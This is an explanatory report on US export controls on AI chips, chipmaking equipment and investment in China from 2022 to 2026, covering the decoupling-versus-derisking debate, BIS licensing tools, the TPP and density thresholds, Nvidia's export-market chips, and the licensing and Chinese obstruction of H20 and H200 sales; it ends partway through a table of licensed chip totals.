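# Decoupling and derisking in AI supply chains: US controls on chips, chipmaking tools and researchers, and their effect on Chinese AI

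## What decoupling and derisking mean, and what an AI chip depends on

Decoupling and derisking are rival descriptions of what Western governments are doing to their economic ties with China. Decoupling means cutting economic ties between two countries across a whole sector or economy. Derisking means limiting only the ties that a government judges dangerous, by restricting sensitive exports and reducing dependence on the other country, while other trade continues. Since 2023, American and European officials have said that they are derisking, not decoupling.

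That denial is hardest to assess for artificial intelligence. Developers train and run large AI models on many thousands of specialised chips, whose processing power people in the field call compute. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for selling its best AI chips to China, for selling the machines that make such chips, and for some of the work that Americans do for Chinese chip factories. The two countries still trade soybeans, phones and furniture, at tariffs that change for other reasons. Someone looking at all of that trade could fairly call the policy derisking, while a buyer of AI chips in Shenzhen could fairly call it decoupling.

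### How the language changed

The US used such measures before they were called decoupling or derisking. In April 2018, during Donald Trump's first term, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces US export controls, barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. BIS had concluded that ZTE lied to it in a case about illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE relied on American chips, and within a month it announced that it had stopped its main operations. The administration lifted the ban that summer in exchange for a $1 billion fine and new management.

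Huawei, a larger company in the same business, got no such reprieve. In May 2019 BIS put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Factories in Taiwan kept making chips to Huawei's designs, so in 2020 BIS extended its rules to cover those factories.

These measures targeted particular companies. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argued for restricting a whole class of technology, in a speech that the White House published. Until then, American policy had followed a "sliding scale", which required staying only a couple of generations ahead of competitors. Sullivan thought this was out of date and said the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He credited that year's sanctions on Russia with forcing its military to use chips from dishwashers,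 and concluded that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" as well as prevent harm. Three weeks later BIS issued its first rules on AI chips for China.

The milder term, derisking, came from the European Commission. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), argued in *Speech by President von der Leyen on EU-China relations* that decoupling was neither viable nor in Europe's interest, and that Europe should "de-risk" instead. She said China took 9% of the EU's goods exports and supplied more than 20% of its goods imports, and called most of this trade "un-risky". The exceptions she named were technologies with military uses, investments that come with forced transfers of know-how, and Europe's reliance on China for 98% of its rare earths, 93% of its magnesium and 97% of its lithium. Her programme included export controls among its tools, but much of it was work for Europe to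 do at home or with friendly countries, such as building clean-technology factories and signing trade agreements with other suppliers.

Four weeks later, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) adopted her phrase: "we are for de-risking and diversifying, not decoupling". He described the chip controls as a "small yard and high fence", meaning strict protection for a small number of technologies. In May the leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, put "de-risking not de-coupling" into their joint statement. Sullivan did not use his April speech to withdraw the aim he had set out in September, and the October rules stayed as they were.

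The second Trump administration's *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025) says trade with China "should be balanced and focused on non-sensitive factors", within what the administration hoped could be a "genuinely mutually advantageous economic relationship". That is close to derisking, but the strategy also sets a much larger goal, that the United States must never depend on any outside power for core components necessary to its defence or economy, from raw materials to finished products. Sullivan had said in 2023 that building everything at home was neither feasible nor desirable. A commentator in Chatham House's *Trump’s new national security strategy* (2025) doubted that Washington could both "restore American economic independence" and build a trade relationship that also benefits Beijing, and asked whether the administration was pursuing decoupling.

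### The objection that the two words name one policy

Some Chinese scholars hoped at first that von der Leyen's phrase meant Europe was distancing itself from the United States, according to *Beijing's Emerging Assessment of De-risking* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. That hope faded over the summer of 2023, as the G7 adopted the term, the EU published an economic security strategy and Washington announced limits on investment in China. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences concluded that the real aim was still "de-Chinaization". Jian Junbo of Fudan University thought "derisking" was useful because it was vague enough for people who disagreed about China policy to support it.

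Zhu Feng, a professor of international relations at Nanjing University, put the argument most plainly in *De-risking is just decoupling in disguise* (2023), a Bloomberg report published by Fortune. He said that talk of decoupling had brought the United States considerable international pressure and that the new term gave it room to manoeuvre, but he saw no resulting change in policy. China's official news agency and foreign minister said much the same at the time, though their statements deserve some scepticism because Beijing had an obvious interest in splitting Europe from Washington. Zhu's point holds without them, because BIS tightened the chip rules that October even though the language had softened.

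Some Western writers agreed. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *The Risks of De-Risking*, noted that the word already had an awkward meaning in his field. The US Treasury says banks "de-risk" when they indiscriminately drop whole categories of customers rather than assess them one by one. This is how narrow financial sanctions end up doing broad damage. Drezner suspected that the chip controls would do the same, and quoted the historian Adam Tooze, who said that "targeted" measures had already spread to Huawei, the whole chip supply chain and most of China's major research universities. Tooze overstated the spread to universities, since neither Peking University nor Tsinghua was on the Entity List in 2023, but he was right that the measures were expanding.

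One contributor to a Brookings collection of responses to Sullivan's speech objected from the opposite side, accepting that derisking differed from decoupling but arguing that it was too little. The contributor thought that trade with even a disarmed China would corrode American liberty and prosperity, and so "Decoupling is essential". This objection is some evidence for the officials' claim that they were not pursuing decoupling, because someone who wanted it did not think they were.

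The officials' reply rests on scope. Sullivan said in April 2023 that the controls were no "technology blockade", that they covered a narrow slice of technology, and that trade between the two countries had set a record the year before. In a second speech the next year, Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution*, listed the questions his colleagues asked before controlling anything:

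- Is the technology, or will it become, foundational to national security?
- Where does the United States have a distinct advantage that competitors are trying hardest to close, and where is it behind and open to coercion?
- Could competitors quickly find a substitute, at home or in a third country?
- How broad a coalition of allies would support the control and keep it up?

These four questions do limit which controls are imposed, since a government that wanted to cut all ties would not need to ask about substitutes. But none of them concerns the trade that a control would destroy, and under the second, a competitor's effort to catch up counts as a reason to act. Officials could therefore apply all four in good faith and still cut off an entire sector.

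Zhou Xiaoming, a former Chinese diplomat whom Bloomberg also quoted, called the policy "partial decoupling", meaning decoupling in the areas that Western governments choose. That seems the most accurate short description from either side in 2023. Decoupling can apply to a sector as well as to an economy, so a country can decouple in AI chips and derisk overall. The argument keeps repeating because both sides can cite true facts.

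### Three tests

To get further than the labels, it helps to ask about coverage, aim and dependence separately.

*Coverage* is how much trade the restrictions affect. The White House reported in its 2025 strategy that China's exports to the United States fell from 4% of Chinese GDP in 2017 to slightly over 2%. This is a poor measure of the chip controls because it counts Chinese exports, while the controls restrict sales to China. Tariffs also account for much of the fall, China's GDP grew in the meantime, and, as the White House conceded, Chinese goods still reach the United States through Mexico and other countries. A better measure would be the share of trade that needs a licence and does not get one, with AI chips counted separately.

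*Aim* is whether a government wants to protect itself or to hold the other side back. It is the hardest of the three to judge, because the same chip can be used to train a targeting system or a shopping assistant. A government that only wants to keep chips from the Chinese military may still refuse them to every Chinese buyer because it can't tell the buyers apart. Stated purposes therefore matter, and Sullivan's 2022 speech is evidence against a purely protective aim. He called for the largest possible lead, which a country can pursue by advancing faster itself, but he did so in a passage about export controls.

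*Dependence* is how much a country relies on the other, and refusing to sell chips does not directly reduce it. In 2023 Sullivan said that China processed more than 80% of the world's critical minerals and that the United States made around 10% of the world's chips. If those shares stay the same while exports shrink, the United States will have given up sales without reducing its dependence, which is not what von der Leyen meant by derisking.

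A policy can pass one of these tests as derisking and fail another.

### One AI chip, from design to data centre

The controls are possible only because a few companies dominate AI chip production, and most of them are in the United States or in countries allied or friendly with it. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is an example of a chip that depends on such companies.

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chip but owns no factory to make it. Its engineers lay out roughly 80 billion transistors using specialised design software, nearly all of which comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Synopsys and Cadence are American, while Siemens EDA has a German owner but does much of its work in the United States. Nvidia leads the AI chip market by a wide margin, and its main American rivals are AMD, Google and Amazon.

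The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The H100's foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, which makes roughly nine in ten of the world's most advanced logic chips. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are the only other firms near the frontier. China's best foundry, SMIC, is some generations behind.

TSMC builds the chip in dozens of layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through or off a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch away material or deposit more. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths of 193 nanometres or longer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and print in one pass patterns that take DUV machines several. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier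 of EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. ASML and the Japanese firm Nikon share the market for advanced DUV machines. For etching, deposition and inspection, a leading factory depends on Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American, and on Tokyo Electron of Japan.

A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so the H100 carries 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce almost all of it. TSMC then does most of the packaging, which involves mounting the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a slice of silicon that wires them together. In 2023 and 2024, packaging limited the supply of Nvidia's chips more than the printing of the silicon did.

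Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, such as Foxconn and Quanta, fit the packaged chips into servers, typically eight to a server. The largest buyers are American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. They link thousands of servers into a data centre and either use the compute themselves or rent it out over the internet. A customer in Beijing can therefore use a chip in a Malaysian data centre, which the early export rules did little to restrict.

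Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same amount on paper. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia's later B200 is rated at roughly 2,250 trillion, so it counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. BIS uses a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation. The H100's TPP is about 15,800. A November 2026 rule on rented computing applies above a total of 12 million TPP, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the American law firm Morrison Foerster. That threshold equals the TPP of about 760 H100s.

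The unit is convenient but a bit crude, because it leaves out memory, networking, software and the hours a chip stands idle. Nvidia's H100 and H200 each count as one unit because they do arithmetic at the same speed, but the H200 has more and faster memory and runs many models noticeably faster.

### Licences, the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

No single country controls this chain. The United States leads in design, design software and several kinds of machine, while the factories, the EUV machines and most of the memory are abroad. BIS has legal tools for both halves. (It usually drafts its own rules, though BIS (2026) credited the November rule on rented computing to the Treasury and the National Security Council.)

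A licence is permission to send a given item to a given recipient. Most American exports don't need one. To find out whether an export does, the exporter looks up the item on BIS's control list, then checks where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. If it needs a licence, BIS reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy.

The outcome of a licence application depends on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse the licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits. A licence requirement can therefore amount to anything from paperwork to a ban. In a rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS moved some AI chips for customers in China to case-by-case review, provided the applicant certifies, among other things, that the sale will not delay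 orders from American customers. It kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, so a Chinese firm may find it easier to get such a chip at home than for a subsidiary abroad.

According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS has required a licence since November 2023 for advanced chips going to any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is, even if the chips are delivered to another country, such as Singapore. In guidance issued in May 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters should keep applying for these licences, even though it had stopped enforcing other rules on shipments to third countries (BIS, 2026).

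The Entity List restricts exports to particular recipients. In 2018 Congress authorised BIS to list foreign persons it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy, and to restrict any controlled item going to them. An interdepartmental committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. A listing normally covers only the legal entity it names, so a listed company can try to buy through a sister firm. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but suspended the change six weeks later during a trade truce with Beijing. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

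The foreign direct product rule lets BIS control chips made abroad. US export law covers goods in or from the United States, and foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content, usually 25%. A chip from a Taiwanese factory contains little or none. Under the foreign direct product rule, the manufacturer still needs an American licence if the factory used certain American technology or software, or machines that derive from them, and the chip is going to a destination or company that BIS has specified. This applies even though nothing has been shipped from the United States. Every leading-edge factory uses American machines, so the rule covers nearly every advanced chip.

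BIS combined the two tools in October 2023. It added two Chinese AI chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries to the Entity List, 13 entities in all, and applied the foreign direct product rule to them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that any foundry making chips for these companies needs a BIS licence before it can deliver them. Biren could still design chips, but TSMC could no longer freely make them. This complicates the coverage test, because a control that restricts few products can still bind many companies around the world.

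### The main rules, 2022 to 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, and for Americans' support of advanced Chinese chip factories.
- 17 October 2023: BIS lowers the bar to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to stay under it, and covers more countries and Chinese-owned firms abroad.
- 2 December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more types of equipment, and puts 140 more organisations on the Entity List.
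- 13 January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips with compliance due from 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).
- 15 January 2025: BIS makes foundries presume that an advanced chip is a restricted one unless they can show otherwise.
- April 2025: BIS tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had slowed down for that market.
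- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 30 September 2025: BIS extends its restrictions to majority-owned affiliates of listed companies, and suspends the change on 10 November.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and similar chips for China to case-by-case review, alongside a 25% tariff that Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* connects to President Trump's decision to allow the sales.
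- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries still need licences.
- 19 November 2026: BIS restricts chips for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, requires licences for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The US limits investment as well as trade in goods. Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 bar Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop certain advanced chips and AI systems, and require them to report some other investments in the same fields.

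## How the rules decide which chips need a licence

A chip's specification sheet usually gives enough information to calculate whether it needs a licence for China. BIS has changed the calculation twice since October 2022, and Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market have closely followed the wording of the rules.

### October 2022: speed and connections

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two conditions, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both:

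- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more.
- It could exchange data with other chips, not counting memory, at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, adding both directions together.

The score includes bit length because chips process short numbers faster than long ones. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second can typically perform 600 trillion 8-bit ones, and both give a score of 4,800. The score therefore doesn't depend on which figure the manufacturer advertises.

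The condition on connections exists because developers train large models by splitting the work among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. A fast chip with slow connections spends much of its time waiting. The condition also spared gaming cards, which do arithmetic quickly but have slow connections to each other.

Nvidia's A100, its best chip of 2020, scores 4,992 and has connections of exactly 600 GB/s. BIS very likely chose its thresholds with the A100 in mind. The newer H100 scores more than three times the limit and has connections of 900 GB/s.

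A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by designing chips that failed one. It sold China the A800, an A100 with its connections cut to 400 GB/s, and later the H800, an H100 with its connections cut to the same speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) notes that Nvidia also reduced the H800's 64-bit performance. The chip test did not require this second cut, which had little effect on AI developers because 64-bit arithmetic is mainly used for scientific simulation. The H800 was as fast as the H100 at the bit lengths used in AI.

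Slower connections hurt performance, but engineers could work around them by arranging the calculation so that chips exchanged less data or exchanged it while computing. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this on a few thousand H800s. A year after the first rule, BIS concluded that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

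### October 2023: speed and density

In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency dropped the condition on connections, so reducing them no longer helped. It also tidied up the measure of speed, which became TPP. Companies had complained that the 2022 notes allowed several ways of doing the sum, and BIS agreed. The full definition, which BIS reprinted in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is:

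TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what it does when running an AI model. The industry counts each step as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest score counts. BIS ignores the "sparse" speed that manufacturers also advertise, which the chip reaches only by skipping zeros in the data.

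The fastest server version of Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, half the sparse figure of 3,958 trillion that Nvidia advertises. At 16 bits it performs 989.5 trillion. Multiplying the speed in trillions by the number of bits gives 15,832 in both cases (1,979 × 8 and 989.5 × 16).

The new element was performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

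A die is a single piece of silicon. The applicable area is the total area of a chip's logic dies made with modern three-dimensional transistors, so a designer can't lower the density by adding a cheap die with older transistors. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4.

BIS combined the two numbers into two tiers for data-centre chips:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density | Rule for sales to China in 2023 |
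|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notify BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notify BIS, which has 25 days to object |

BIS added the density test to stop buyers from purchasing "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would be as powerful when combined. If Nvidia cut the H100 into four, each quarter would have a TPP of 3,958, which is under 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would stay in the upper tier. The density test doesn't apply below a TPP of 1,600, so a tenth of an H100, with a TPP of 1,583, would need no licence under this test. A buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which is expensive and slow, and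 BIS seems to have relied on that.

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt below a TPP of 4,800, and above it they need only the notification. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,300, was over this limit. Within months Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D for China, with about 11% fewer cores and a TPP below 4,800.

### How the H20 fits under the limits

The H20 was Nvidia's main data-centre chip for China after the 2023 rule. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its die is 814 mm², the same size as the H100's, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

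The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 32 points, or 1.3%, below the threshold for the first row of the lower tier. Its density of 2.9 is below the second row's minimum of 3.2. The chip also falls well short of both rows of the upper tier. Nvidia could therefore sell it to China without even notifying BIS.

The large die helps the chip comply. Nvidia switched off much of the H100's arithmetic but kept the silicon, and idle silicon still counts as area. On a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the same speed would have pushed the density above 3.2. A faster chip was hardly possible, because a chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more needs over 1,500 square millimetres of silicon to escape the lower tier, and lithography machines can print a die of only about 860.

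Del Sozzo and colleagues name two other chips that Nvidia designed mainly for export under these rules, the L20 and the L2. Each of the three chips falls just below a different limit in the table. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, the L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of about 3.14, just under the limit of 3.2, and the L2 has a TPP of 1,544, just under the limit of 1,600.

Designing chips to fall just below the threshold is legitimate. Because the threshold is published, companies know exactly what they may sell, and one that offers less performance than the rule allows puts itself at a disadvantage. Chipmakers will therefore cut whatever BIS measures and keep or improve everything else. A vaguer rule would be harder to design around, but it would also be harder for exporters to follow, and BIS had already heard complaints that the 2022 rule was too complex.

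### January 2026: a ceiling for case-by-case review

The January 2026 rule left those tiers in place and added a ceiling above them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, for a chip that needs a licence for China if its TPP is less than 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is less than 6,500 GB/s. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read and write its memory. The total includes all of a chip's memory, whether high-bandwidth stacks or the cheaper memory used on gaming cards.

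This table gives Nvidia's specifications for the chips discussed so far and for the B200, from its Blackwell generation:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Connections to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 900 |
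| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 1,800 |

The H200 is at about three quarters of both ceilings, while the B200 exceeds both. BIS also names AMD's MI325X as qualifying. By AMD's specifications, it has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS appears to have set the ceilings just above it. The 25% tariff that came with the rule uses the same units. One of its bands covers TPPs between 14,000 and 17,500, according to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, and the H200 falls in the middle of that band.

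BIS made it harder to design a chip to fit these limits than the earlier ones. Half a B200 would have a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, comfortably within both ceilings. But BIS caps exports of each product at half the total computing power of that product bought by American customers, so a chip made only for China would have a quota of zero. The applicant must also explain any change to the specifications since launch. BIS used to take a chip's speed from the manufacturer's brochure, but an independent American laboratory must now test samples from each shipment.

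### What TPP leaves out

The table shows how Nvidia responded to each test. The H800 matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower connections to other chips. The H20's arithmetic speed was 85% lower than the H100's, but its connections were just as fast and its memory was faster.

Fast memory matters most when a model is answering users. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, which the H20 can read in 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in 21. For a single user, the H20 is therefore almost a fifth faster, even though its TPP is less than one sixth of the H100's.

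The H20's advantage shrinks as more people use the chip at once. A chip can read the model's parameters once and apply them to every user's next token, so each extra user adds arithmetic but doesn't require reading the parameters again. On paper, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 users on the H20 and nearly 300 on the H100. These figures ignore the memory that each conversation takes up, and including it would favour the H20 somewhat. The H20 is far behind at training and reading long prompts, which also depend mainly on arithmetic. TPP is therefore a reasonable measure of a chip's value for training but a poor one for running models.

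BIS has partly accepted this. When it imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed. The 2026 rule then added memory bandwidth to the published ceiling. Applicants must report a chip's connection speed, but BIS sets no limit on it.

Another weakness is that the test looks at one chip at a time. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls assume the government can stop restricted buyers from combining many weaker chips, but do nothing themselves to make that possible. Matching the paper speed of one H100 takes 6.7 H20s, which draw nearly four times the electricity. That is a real cost, though a determined buyer can pay it. (The November 2026 rule on rented computing does add up TPP across chips.)

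TPP also doesn't account for software, which determines how much of a chip's rated speed a customer actually gets. According to figures from Del Sozzo and colleagues, AMD's best chip of 2025 was 12% faster than Nvidia's at 16-bit arithmetic, yet Nvidia still dominated the market. They attribute much of that dominance to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which is more efficient and more widely supported than its rivals. Two chips with the same TPP can therefore differ greatly in value to a buyer, and a Chinese chip that matches an American chip's TPP may still be less useful.

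### What happens to a fixed threshold

The TPP limit has stayed at 4,800 since 2022, while the best chips have become much faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues examined Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found that 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, the best chip's performance more than quadruples every three years. Nvidia's A100 was 4% above the limit in 2022. Its B300, from 2025, has a TPP of about 56,000, nearly twelve times the limit.

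A fixed threshold therefore gets stricter every year even if BIS does nothing. This serves Sullivan's 2022 aim of the largest possible lead, because American buyers get faster chips while Chinese buyers stay under the same limit. It fits less well with the idea of a small yard, because ordinary products eventually exceed the limit too. BIS anticipated this in 2023 and exempted slower chips outside data centres, partly so that the rule would not catch more and more of them.

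The growing gap also makes the threshold harder to defend commercially. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300, the best Nvidia chip in the United States, had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, and that allowing the H200 cuts this gap to 3.54 times. Measured against the B300, the gap under the 2022 rule was also 3.54 times, because that rule allowed the H800, which has the same TPP as the H200. The gap in TPP per dollar was much smaller, and allowing the H200 cuts it from 5.16 times to 2.57. These theoretical figures ignore memory, so they overstate how far behind an H20 was for running models.

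Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the change in the agency's press release by saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". That is a fair criticism of a fixed number, but the TPP of the best chip Nvidia could hope to sell to China rose from 2,368 to 15,832 in a single step.

BIS's January 2025 rule for foundries includes a threshold that rises on a schedule. One way a foundry can clear a chip is to show that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, that limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The ceiling of 21,000 has no such schedule, and the B300 is already at 2.7 times that level.

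## Selling older chips to China under licence

In April 2025 BIS began to require a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to avoid needing one. By November 2026 the agency had licensed Chinese companies to buy hundreds of thousands of much faster chips. Most of those chips had not reached mainland China, and the Chinese government had become the main obstacle.

### The H20 in 2025

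The April requirement worked as a ban for three months, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders. In mid-July the company said officials had promised to grant licences. Particle.news' *Trump Administration to Clear Nvidia H20 Chip Exports to China* connects the reversal to talks with Beijing over rare-earth magnets. Nvidia already had an estimated 600,000 to 900,000 H20s and ordered another 300,000 from TSMC. Lawmakers including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren urged Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to restore the stricter controls.

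In August President Trump said he had asked Nvidia for 20% of its revenue from H20 sales to China in exchange for export licences, and had settled for 15%. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308, a comparable chip. Lawyers doubted that the government could collect the money, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law bars BIS from charging a fee for considering a licence application.

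Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, so the US government's 15% share would have been only about $7.5 million. Chinese officials had already started telling companies not to buy the chip.

### The H200 and the 25% payment

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reports that his advisers had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding the market to overwhelm Huawei. A person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg that Trump saw little security risk in the H200 because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance. But Huawei gets that performance by linking hundreds of slower chips, so offering a comparable system doesn't show that it can make enough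 such systems to meet Chinese demand.

The new payment was 25%, and the administration changed how it would be collected. According to the technology news site Tom's Hardware, TSMC makes each H200 in Taiwan and ships it to the United States for inspection, where the government charges the 25% as an import duty. Nvidia then exports the chip to China. Because the duty is a tariff on imports, it avoids the ban on taxing exports, at least in form. Some commentators still regard it as an illegal fee for a licence.

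### How BIS handled the applications

BIS set out its conditions for these sales in January 2026, but no chips had shipped by late February. By May the agency had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that the group of licensed buyers had grown but deliveries were negligible.

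Some of the delay came from BIS itself. The agency had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, and approvals were taking months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from more than 20 people. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, insisted on examining nearly every application himself.

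In November 2026, however, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressured staff in recent months to speed up approvals of H200 sales, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. According to Stanciuc's (2026) summary of the report, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, he sometimes did so over the objections of other agencies. Both accounts of Kessler can be true, since an official who reads every file can delay most of them and hurry a few. The sources are all anonymous, but if they are right about the objections, the review was less of a case-by-case judgement than the January rule promised, because other departments take part in it to raise such objections.

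Four of the approved buyers gave critics another reason to object. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of companies that it alleges work with the Chinese military. The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing and doesn't bar anyone from selling chips to the companies on it. The Pentagon also added some of the buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

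### Beijing discourages purchases

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025, two weeks after the H20's reprieve, and asked it to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip. Nvidia denied there were any. Lutnick had said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", and the Financial Times later reported that senior Chinese officials had found his remarks insulting. Officials pressed companies to avoid the H20, and in September told the largest ones to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. That autumn customs officers stepped up checks for Nvidia chips at major ports.

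The H200 was a much better product, but at first it had no more success. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officers had told import agents they would not let the chip into China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* explains that China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, then took charge of approving each purchase. The US government was also reviewing these sales case by case.

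Beijing relaxed its restrictions a little in the summer. According to a July report in The Information, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Officials wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, the first sizeable deliveries. Regulators wanted companies to keep most of the chips allowed under their American licences in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run that many.

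### How many chips BIS licensed, and how many arrived

We can estimate the totals from three disclosures in November 2026. On 6 November, Reuters reported on the stock of Nvidia chips in Hong Kong (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, republished by AsiaOne, 2026). On 17 November, Nvidia announced its quarterly results (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, republished by AsiaOne, 2026). On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS's licensing records (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026).

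| Stage | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to export | 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| BIS licensed | 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips | Inquisitr |
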